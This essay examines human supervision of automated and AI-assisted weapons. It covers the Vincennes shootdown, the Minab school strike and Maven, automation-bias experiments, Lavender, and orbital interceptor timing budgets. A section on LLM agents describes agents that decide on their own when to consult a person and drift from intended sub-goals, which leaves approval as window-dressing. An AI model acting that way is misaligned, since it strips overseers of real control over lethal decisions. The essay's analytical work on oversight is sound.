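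Aegis tracked the airliner accurately. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used, and followed its usual route towards Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, had the ship's data tapes analysed second by second. The tapes showed a continuous climb and a civilian transponder code throughout.

The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. An operator had selected its track as it left the airport, but for almost 90 seconds his identification device kept receiving signals from the area around the runway. It probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground, and he announced an F-14. In roughly the last half minute before the decision to fire, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at his own station would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested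 "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The ship's senior air-warfare officer passed the reports to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking the readout on the console in front of him.

Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats, which had fired on his helicopter. He knew Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the approaching aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings. Its pilots were probably too busy with their climb to monitor the emergency channel. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10 away. He launched two missiles about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, and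 they killed all 290 people aboard.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, describes the crew that shot down the Tornado but not the crew of the Vincennes. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer system's data. The Vincennes crew already had the kind of control that the Defense Science Board later recommended for Patriot, and they used it to act on a mistaken report.

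Fogarty found that Aegis "functioned as designed", but the design made altitude, an important number, hard to see. The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show it in real time, so they had to look at a separate readout or listen to someone who had. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens. Crowe, who also concluded that the system had not malfunctioned, wanted further work on how the displays served people making rapid decisions. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, also pointed to how Rogers had arranged his team. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer took over the old post, which removed a check on the reports. Crist did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

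Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. Crist mostly agreed, but issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-warfare officer for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe objected that the officer's conduct was not culpable and that, with so much publicity, a letter meant to be private could no longer serve its purpose. The Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, ordered Crist to withdraw the letter. Lawsuits and a dispute over compensation followed, but the investigation led to no formal sanctions for any member of the crew.

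Crowe was an awkward choice to review the investigation because he had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported those claims when Fogarty's findings contradicted them. Crowe's review accepted the corrected facts but held Iran principally responsible because its boats had started the fighting. Fogarty had written only that Iran shared responsibility, because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. Crowe defended Rogers on the grounds that a captain who waits until he has resolved every doubt may lose his ship. That argument still has force, but it is less convincing for an officer who could have found the correct altitude by looking down.

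### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike involved a planning system rather than an autonomous weapon. US Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data to help staff select targets and coordinate operations, but people still had to approve the targets.

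The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 article by Bloomberg reporters, published in the Los Angeles Times. It is based on interviews with anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described an accumulation of small failures with no single catastrophic decision.

There is strong evidence that the target data were out of date. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) relays Associated Press reporting that the school had a website and appeared on online maps. The article also describes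 a preliminary Pentagon finding in March that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg found that one analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

The role of AI is less certain. The officials said the site went into Maven under its old military label, along with other possible targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. They also said some staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told the reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. After the strike, according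 to another unnamed source, Palantir added a function that checks for reasons to disqualify a target. If Maven previously had no such function, it may have worked as specified on a bad record.

AI cannot be the whole explanation, because the record had been wrong for years and a slower process might also have missed the error. Maven may have mattered more because it left people less time to notice the error. The officials said work on target lists that once took staff hours now took several minutes. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

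Cuts to the teams that assess risks to civilians removed another check. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The department has since declined to discuss the details. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", which does not explain why it hit a school. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what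 happened.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a much harsher conclusion. It reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs.

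As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon still described its investigation as ongoing. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would have no effect while the department says the investigation is unfinished. Neither article mentions anyone being disciplined or charged.

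### Did the operators take the blame?

The people nearest an accident are easy to blame because their actions come last. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the moral and legal blame when something goes wrong, which protects the system. The zone may arise by accident or by design, and news coverage can help create it.

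One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought there was too much cooling water, so they shut off the pumps supplying it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the indirect reading they used was misleading. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission identified deeper problems in how the plant was run, but it too wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

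For the idea to fit a military case, the operators must have had little control and must still have received the blame.

| Event | Control available to the people nearest | Official explanation | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A minute, a misleading screen and poor communications | Failed transponder (US); eight factors (UK) | None |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably seconds, with other posts confirming the error | Mistaken identification at three posts | None |
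| Flight 655, 1988 | A few minutes, with correct data available | Errors under stress, and Iran's conduct | None, after the withdrawal of one letter |
| Minab, 2026 | Unclear | None published; unnamed officials cite old data, haste, staff cuts and reliance on AI | None reported by mid-October |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fit Elish's condition of limited control well, but neither government blamed them. Blame fell for a time on the dead airmen instead. Riggs reports that a neighbouring battery was first told the Tornado's crew were at fault, and that news accounts later said they had failed to switch on their transponder. The RAF board rejected this, finding that the navigator had not disabled it by accident or on purpose. These two men came closest to being a moral crumple zone in the Patriot cases, though they had no control over the battery. Nathan White's father feared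 that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical faults, but Central Command disciplined none of them.

Flight 655 fits the public side of Elish's account better. Before the Pentagon released the investigation, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that the blame had fallen on the sailors rather than on Aegis, a controversial system whose reputation was at stake. Fogarty's finding that the equipment worked also resembles the commission's sentence about Three Mile Island. But the sailors had accurate data and a real choice, so it was largely correct to say that they made the decisive errors. Elish's idea concerns misplaced blame, so it applies here only to the extent that the displays and the gun battle made those errors likely. The crew also escaped punishment, so they were blamed publicly but not held legally responsible.

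Minab could still become a clear example of blame falling on the people with the least control. That would happen if the Pentagon, in its report, faults junior staff for trusting Maven but says little about the people who set the timetable or cut the review teams. So far, the anonymous officials have spread the blame more widely. Palantir has said its customer is responsible for the data, but that doesn't settle whether Palantir should have built in the missing check from the start.

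Designers were not held responsible either. The RAF board and the Defense Science Board both criticised Patriot's design or the way the Army had set it up, but neither named a programmer, manager or company as culpable. Their job was to find causes. A list of eight contributory factors helps engineers prevent another accident, but it does not identify who should have acted differently. The completed inquiries mostly held organisations responsible, and did so by making recommendations.

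Armed forces may have reasons that civilian companies lack for not punishing operators. A company can protect its product by blaming an employee, but a navy that punishes a captain for firing in apparent self-defence may make other captains hesitate. Crowe argued that commanders must have "some latitude" to act on uncertain information. Leniency towards a crew that followed the rules also keeps a court from examining those rules, which protects the senior officers who wrote them. The published findings are consistent with both motives and don't show which mattered more.

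These cases are too few and too similar to support a general rule about blame. American forces fired in all of them, and Americans ran every investigation except those by the RAF board and the UN mission. Another country might treat its operators more harshly. The cases are also well known because many people died or because the victims were allies. Episodes in which someone held fire, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, seldom lead to a public inquiry, so these cases cannot show how often human supervision works. Elish chose her examples as cautionary tales and did not claim to measure how common moral crumple zones are. The three completed American inquiries do refute the claim that the nearest operator is always held responsible. They also show that an armed force can investigate a disaster in detail, publish serious criticisms of its own equipment and procedures, and still hold no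 individual to account.

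## What a human supervisor can do in the time available

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the captain of the Vincennes had less than four. The operator in the interceptor case had an abort command and did not use it. No one can fairly blame a supervisor for letting a weapon fire without knowing whether the supervisor had time to stop it and whether the screen showed any reason to.

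### Six steps and a deadline

To stop an attack, a supervisor has to notice that something is happening, understand what it is, decide to intervene, obtain authority if the rules require it, send the command, and wait for the command to take effect. Call the times for these steps n, u, d, a, s and e. Call T the time from the first visible sign of trouble until the harm becomes irreversible. The supervisor can prevent the harm only if

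n + u + d + a + s + e < T

The table applies this to two cases, with invented times. In the slow case, an armed drone is flying to bomb a vehicle depot when its camera begins to show families sheltering there. In the fast case, an air-defence battery in automatic mode has classified an airliner as a missile and will launch in 30 seconds.

| Step | Drone | Air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 min | 5 s |
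| Understand | 3 min | 15 s |
| Decide | 1 min | 5 s |
| Obtain authority | 6 min | 20 s |
| Send the command | 5 s | 2 s |
| Command takes effect | 10 s | 1 s |
| Total | 14 min 15 s | 48 s |
| Time until irreversible | 20 min | 30 s |

The drone's supervisor has almost six minutes to spare, but most of the risk comes from the call to headquarters. If the duty officer takes 12 minutes to answer instead of six, the bombs fall 15 seconds before the supervisor can stop them.

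At the battery, the missile launches 18 seconds before an abort could take effect. A faster console would hardly help, because sending the command and waiting for it to take effect take only three seconds. Letting the operator abort without permission would cut the average total to 28 seconds, two seconds less than the time available. But if the total varies with a standard deviation of eight seconds, the operator will still be too late about four times in ten.

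Designers can also extend the deadline. If the crew can destroy its own missile during the first 15 seconds of flight, T becomes 45 seconds. That is still too little time if the crew must ask permission, but plenty if it doesn't have to.

Having enough time to intervene matters most with a human on the loop, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody acts. With a human in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire if time runs out. That saves an airliner mistaken for a missile, but a real missile may then kill the crew. Commanders who expect real missiles therefore have good reason to demand very quick approvals or switch to automatic mode. The interceptors' operator was on the loop, with a deadline much closer to the battery's than to the drone's.

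### When every indicator looks normal

The supervisor first has to notice the problem, and may never do so. Malfunctions often leave signs that engineers can build alarms for, such as two sensors that disagree or a weapon that turns the wrong way, but no alarm goes off when a system correctly follows a bad objective.

The interceptor operator's display used the same incomplete table as the weapon, so comparing the two could not reveal the missing flight notice. To object, the operator needed information from outside the system, perhaps from a live broadcast of the crew boarding or a call to the office that receives flight notices. Finding it would have lengthened the second step, when there was already very little time for it.

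Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong guidance, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A supervisor who lets a mistaken attack proceed because it follows the system's objective may make both. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A long record of correct engagements would therefore make the operator less likely to question a mistaken one.

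### Why people with enough time still fail

Supervising an automatic system mostly means watching it, and people are bad at watching for rare events. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She was drawing on earlier laboratory studies.

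Bainbridge also described how supervisors lose skill. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the abnormal situations, which need more skill. And where designers have installed a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can hardly check each decision as the computer makes it. On the invented figures used earlier, the constellation would fire about once in 25 years. An operator could spend a career at the console without seeing a real engagement, and would have practised only on the emergencies a trainer had thought to simulate.

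Colleagues don't always make up for this. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, describes research on flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They followed those cues more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and talked less with each other before deciding.

An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that a soldier who approves each strike by five drones is clearly in control, while one who supervises 50 or 100 has a mostly symbolic role. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and each drone sends an approval request every ten minutes, five drones take up a quarter of the soldier's time and 20 take up all of it. With 50 drones the soldier has only 12 seconds for each request, and with 100 only six. Requests also tend to arrive in bunches, so the checks would get worse well before the average workload reached its limit.

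Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* concludes that operators have, in some ways, less control than the designers and commanders who act before them, but that only operators can watch the system as it runs and stop an engagement that is going wrong.

### What experiments have found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reported the largest study of automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either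 extensively tested or still in testing.

People who knew least about AI switched answers about 20% of the time when an AI advised them. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching was often right, so these rates don't measure mistakes. The participants were members of the public, surveyed in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

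In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough for participants to see the error, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. That is encouraging, although the cadets differed from the civilians in more than their training and took the test three years later. The study covered only errors of commission, so it does not show how cadets would do when no alert sounds.

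The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is generally sensible, but the interceptors had passed every test too, and a supervisor who trusted them for that reason would have been more inclined to let them fire.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure includes people who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch, so it doesn't necessarily show widespread distrust of AI.

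*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test of 81 officer cadets in Australia. Each played a gunner protecting colleagues from a distance, watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching, and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those an AI would display, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect, even in a second group that watched blurred films. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

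The cadets could not rely on their own eyesight either. In one set of clear films, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a stranger in military clothing held a rifle, but 32% when the stranger held an oddly shaped camera. Correct labels apparently did nothing to prevent the mistaken shootings, and most cadets who made wrong decisions were confident they were right.

The largest recent test with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information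 came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. It is weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because being willing to approve a strike is different from being able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The participants also weren't fighting a war or working through a long list of targets.

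### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about hurried human review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends people as targets but does not fire weapons. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that Lavender scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to, or be close to, a militant group. The army can set a threshold, and people who score above it become targets.

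*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the Gaza war, and that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One source described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

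Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there, and checking each person's sex would have caught only the women among them, however long the check took.

The army disputed this account from the start. In a 2024 reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions. It also said that Lavender's output was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Mimran and Dahan, supported the army's position, describing the AI tools as a very preliminary stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers reviewed the recommendations. Fortune (2024) said it could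 not verify the unnamed officers' accounts.

Later reporting has shifted attention from the reviewers to their commanders. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Even if they are right, the process was no safer, because a low threshold puts more wrong names on the list however long reviewers spend on each. According to an article in the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not show how the army had derived its intelligence, so those leaders may not have known when they were relying on a machine.

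*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that draws on 24 anonymous insiders, revived the dispute in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports the army's reply that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes. *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, in the same newspaper, criticises the film for not verifying its testimony independently and points out that the witnesses discuss different subjects, so their number doesn't corroborate the claims.

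Much now depends on whether the witnesses saw the final decisions. An opinion article, The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that most of them produced early assessments, which others reviewed. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered on 1 October that the witnesses included people involved in final authorisation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out nine months into the war that outsiders cannot fully check such claims without access to the army's systems, and this is still the case. The 20-second figure is still one officer's description of their own practice, which may be accurate but not typical.

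The Israeli experiment does not refute it. If the army told officers that they could adopt Lavender's list without checking it, as Abraham reported, then an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds was following policy and may not have trusted the machine at all. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in senior decisions, not the operator's bias.

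A supervisor who reviews one target at a time, however carefully, is also in no position to judge whether there are too many. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026), a fierce critic of the war, cites the army's own figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or more than 400 a day, and argues that a human signature on each strike indicates very little about the scale of the killing. Shereshevsky, who is more cautious about the effects of AI, shares part of this worry. Human staff might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI could produce 50 in a day, and the laws of war permit an army to attack all of them.

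### When the AI decides what to ask

A commander could at least look up the number Lavender used as its threshold. Davidovic, whose argument against AI agents came up earlier, thinks agents built on language models don't allow even that. An agent can send a drone for a second look, or settle for a lower level of confidence, without asking anyone. Programmers can write a rule about when to consult a person, but if a language model applies the rule, the model decides what it requires. And because an agent remembers earlier missions, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to its supervisor, who cannot tell whether it is using relevant information or has made a mistake.

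Most plans for such agents keep a person at the end to approve the strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer handed over the evidence against him but left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the wrongful charge. Davidovic therefore proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgement must form a meaningful part of the explanation of why a strike happened. Approving a case that an agent has assembled fails this test and is "little more than window-dressing".

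Davidovic argues that people could not monitor the agent's choices as it makes them, because there are too many to follow. The monitor would have to be another AI, which would also need to interpret those choices. People do exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent, but in Davidovic's view an agent that keeps revising its own sub-goals can end up too far from anything they intended.

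The argument is strong, but it could apply to much of ordinary warfare. Commanders have always decided on evidence that somebody else selected, and the captain of the Vincennes acted on spoken reports that were false. An approver can also matter without explaining much of what happens. A doctor who stops one wrong prescription in a thousand explains little about what the other patients take, but may save that one patient's life if there is some way to recognise the wrong prescription. Whether approval is empty therefore depends largely on whether the approver can get evidence that the agent did not choose, and has time to look at it. Davidovic's prosecutor could have got such evidence with a single phone call to the defence.

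Davidovic's own recommendations partly allow for this. One is to keep parts of the agent's control software separate from the language model, and those parts could include the rule for when to ask a person. Another is to test people and agents together as teams.

### Helping the supervisor

The best argument against pessimism about supervision is that its quality varies and armed forces can improve it. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit from training, but doesn't separate that benefit from other possible causes. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information changed how people treated the AI's recommendations, and the researchers believe it made them more thoughtful. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Interfaces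 that made users verify the output worked best. The drone calculation shows how much more time people would have for each decision if they supervised fewer systems, but not how many more errors they would catch.

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes judging supervision by the user's state of mind. "Mindful" control depends on whether the person was present, undistracted and actively thinking about the decision, including about their own tiredness and prejudices. Holland Michel offers it as an alternative to "meaningful human control", the requirement that control over a weapon be real and not nominal, which diplomats have argued over for years. Holland Michel thinks that phrase is too vague, and that an armed force could satisfy it with a responsible chain of command and a kill switch that nobody ever touches.

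This would change what investigators ask after an accident and how consoles are designed. Investigators would ask whether a person was in or on the loop, and also whether that person was attentive, trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly. Holland Michel suggests that an interface could block an approval until the user had checked through other sources that no civilians were near the target.

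That last idea is the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives the supervisor information that the weapon lacks. But a supervisor's state of mind is hard to prove afterwards, and investigators would probably have to infer it from records of how long the supervisor looked at a screen and what they opened. Operators could learn to produce the right records without thinking carefully. The standard could also be unfair to operators, since a person supervising 100 drones cannot be mindful about each one. In that case, the fault would belong to whoever assigned the drones.

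Mindfulness also takes time. Holland Michel accepts this and considers it an advantage, since "It is impossible to rush a mindful act." For the drone approaching the depot, a compulsory check of a second source might take two of the supervisor's six spare minutes and would be well worth doing. At the air-defence battery there is no time for such a check. The interceptors' operator might have fully passed the test of mindfulness, watching the screen closely and thinking hard about what it showed, and still have let the rocket be destroyed.

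## Supervising weapons in orbit

In the interceptor case, the time the operator had available to abort depends mainly on how long a rocket's engines burn, and physicists have published the calculations. By the same calculations, an armed force that wants to give its operators more time to think has to put more interceptors in orbit.

### From ignition to impact

A long-range missile flies under power only at the start of its flight. This boost phase lasts three to five minutes for current intercontinental missiles, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). On a flight from North Korea to the United States, the warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. A defender who attacks during the boost phase can follow the bright exhaust and may destroy the missile before it releases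 warheads and decoys. But interceptors on land or at sea are usually too far away to arrive in time, so designers have considered placing them in orbit.

*Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) describes the sequence of an interception. Infrared sensors on warning satellites can detect the exhaust once the rocket has climbed above any dense cloud, at about 7 km. Jet aircraft and large fires also make bright spots, so computers track a spot until its sideways speed shows that it is a rocket and roughly where it is heading. An interceptor within reach then fires its booster, which accelerates at about ten times the force of gravity to 4 km/s and releases a "kill vehicle". The kill vehicle steers towards the exhaust plume and then towards the cooler body of the missile. It needs no explosive because, at a closing speed of 10 km/s, a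 solid hit releases as much energy as ten times the vehicle's mass in TNT.

The defender must use judgement at one step in this sequence, when determining whether the launch is a hostile missile. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) lists this step first.

### The time budget

Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher summarised a study by the American Physical Society, the main organisation of US physicists. The study group made assumptions that favoured the defender, such as sensors better than any then in orbit. It modelled solid-fuel missiles that burn for 170 seconds and a liquid-fuel missile that burns for 240. The table's breakdown of the detection time comes from *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a 2026 report by Stein, Lewis and Lair for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank.

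| Stage | Solid-fuel missile | Liquid-fuel missile |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket climbs high enough for sensors to see it | 30 s | 45 s |
| Computers track it until they know its heading | 15 s | 20 s |
| Earliest time to fire, with no time to decide | 45 s after launch | 65 s after launch |
| Last safe time for a hit, 5 s before burnout | 165 s after launch | 235 s after launch |
| Time left for the interceptor to fly | 120 s | 170 s |
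| Time left if somebody takes 30 s to decide | 90 s | 140 s |

The timeline for intercepting a solid-fuel missile therefore includes no time for a person to make a judgement. Each second spent deciding would leave the interceptor one second less to reach its target.

Even with a 30-second allowance, an operator would spend much of the time waiting to learn whether the rocket was a threat. Frederick Lamb, who helped lead the original study, estimates in *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) that a defender would usually need at least 30 more seconds to determine whether a rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack trajectory. Space Daily reported the study group's similar warning that a defender might have to decide before knowing whether a launch was a space mission or an attack.

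In the hypothetical case, burn time would distinguish the crewed rocket from a solid-fuel missile, but only after the last safe moment to hit a real missile had passed. A crewed rocket typically burns for eight or nine minutes to reach orbit, while a solid-fuel missile burns for less than three.

### What half a minute costs in satellites

Interceptors in low orbit cross a continent in minutes, so the defender needs enough of them around the globe for another to arrive as each one leaves.

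Suppose that an interceptor flies at speed v for a time t. Its reach is then r = vt, and it can protect a circle of area πr². The interceptors travel on a sphere of radius R, measured from the centre of the Earth, whose area is 4πR². Dividing the sphere by the circle gives the number needed to have one interceptor in reach on average:

N = 4πR² / πr² = 4(R/r)²

With R = 6,700 km, a speed of 4 km/s and the 120 seconds available against a solid-fuel missile, the reach is 480 km and N is about 780. If the decision takes 30 of those seconds, the reach falls to 360 km and N rises to about 1,390.

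| Time to decide | Time to fly | Reach | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 s | 480 km | 780 |
| 10 s | 110 s | 440 km | 930 |
| 30 s | 90 s | 360 km | 1,390 |
| 60 s | 60 s | 240 km | 3,120 |
| 90 s | 30 s | 120 km | 12,500 |

The required constellation grows steeply with decision time because its size varies with the inverse square of each weapon's reach. Ten seconds of decision time adds about a fifth to the constellation, and a full minute quadruples it.

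The 610 extra interceptors needed to gain half a minute would cost between about $0.8 billion and $7.3 billion, not counting launch. The lower figure assumes $1.3 million per interceptor, which Stein and colleagues consider unrealistically low. The higher figure assumes nearly $12 million each, including development, which they estimate from a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. About a fifth of the satellites would also need replacing every year. This is affordable for a programme that the Pentagon prices at $185 billion, but it covers only one missile. Stopping ten missiles launched together from the same place would take ten times as many interceptors, raising the cost of the same half minute to between about $8 billion and $73 billion.

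The formula assumes that interceptors reach full speed at once, never miss and are spread evenly over the Earth. It also ignores the difference in height between the interceptor's orbit and its target, and it puts one interceptor in reach only on average, which leaves gaps. Most of these simplifications make it underestimate the number of satellites needed. Kleppner and colleagues estimated that, with no decision time, it would take about 1,600 satellites to keep at least one, and typically two, in position. The formula gives 780, and acceleration explains part of the difference. An interceptor that takes 40 seconds to reach 4 km/s loses about 80 km of reach, which raises the formula's answer to 1,130. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision roughly doubles that to 2,320.

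Lamb gives an even higher figure of 4,000 interceptors to defend the continental United States against one solid-fuel missile, allowing 30 seconds to assess it. The figure is higher partly because a missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. With that shorter time and acceleration included, the formula gives about 3,800, though the close match may be partly luck.

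The FPRI model uses similar geometry but counts decision time as part of a "release time" that runs from the missile's launch to the interceptor's firing and includes detection. With 30 seconds of release time and interceptors flying at 4 km/s, Stein and colleagues find that stopping a handful of North Korean missiles would require more than 5,000 interceptors. They assume a fast missile that burns for 100 seconds, which North Korea may not be able to build. The simple formula gives about 6,200 interceptors for four such missiles if the constellation covers only latitudes up to North Korea's. Lengthening the release time from 15 to 45 seconds roughly doubles the size of the constellation in their model too.

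Stein and colleagues' 15-second case would leave "functionally no decision time", which they warn could lead to attacks on peaceful space launches. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices programmes for Congress, estimated that 7,800 interceptors would be needed against ten missiles launched nearly at once. Stein and colleagues suspect that the CBO assumed about 15 seconds too. If so, the best-known official estimate describes a constellation that leaves nobody time to object. They oppose space-based interceptors, but many of their assumptions, including the price and the instant acceleration, favour the defender.

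### Star Wars and software nobody could test

The US Air Force began studying orbital interceptors in 1961. The idea became famous after March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, would have used computers to direct sensors and weapons against thousands of Soviet missiles.

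In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised the programme on those computers. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to defence work. In "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems", published that year, he argued that nobody could have good reason to trust the programs. The designers would not know the enemy's missiles and decoys until the battle, and they could not test the whole system under realistic conditions. A battle would last minutes, so engineers could not repair the software during it, as they repair other large programs after release, and operators would have little chance to step in. Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence or mathematical proofs of correctness to solve these problems. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the designers would not know enough to write a correct specification.

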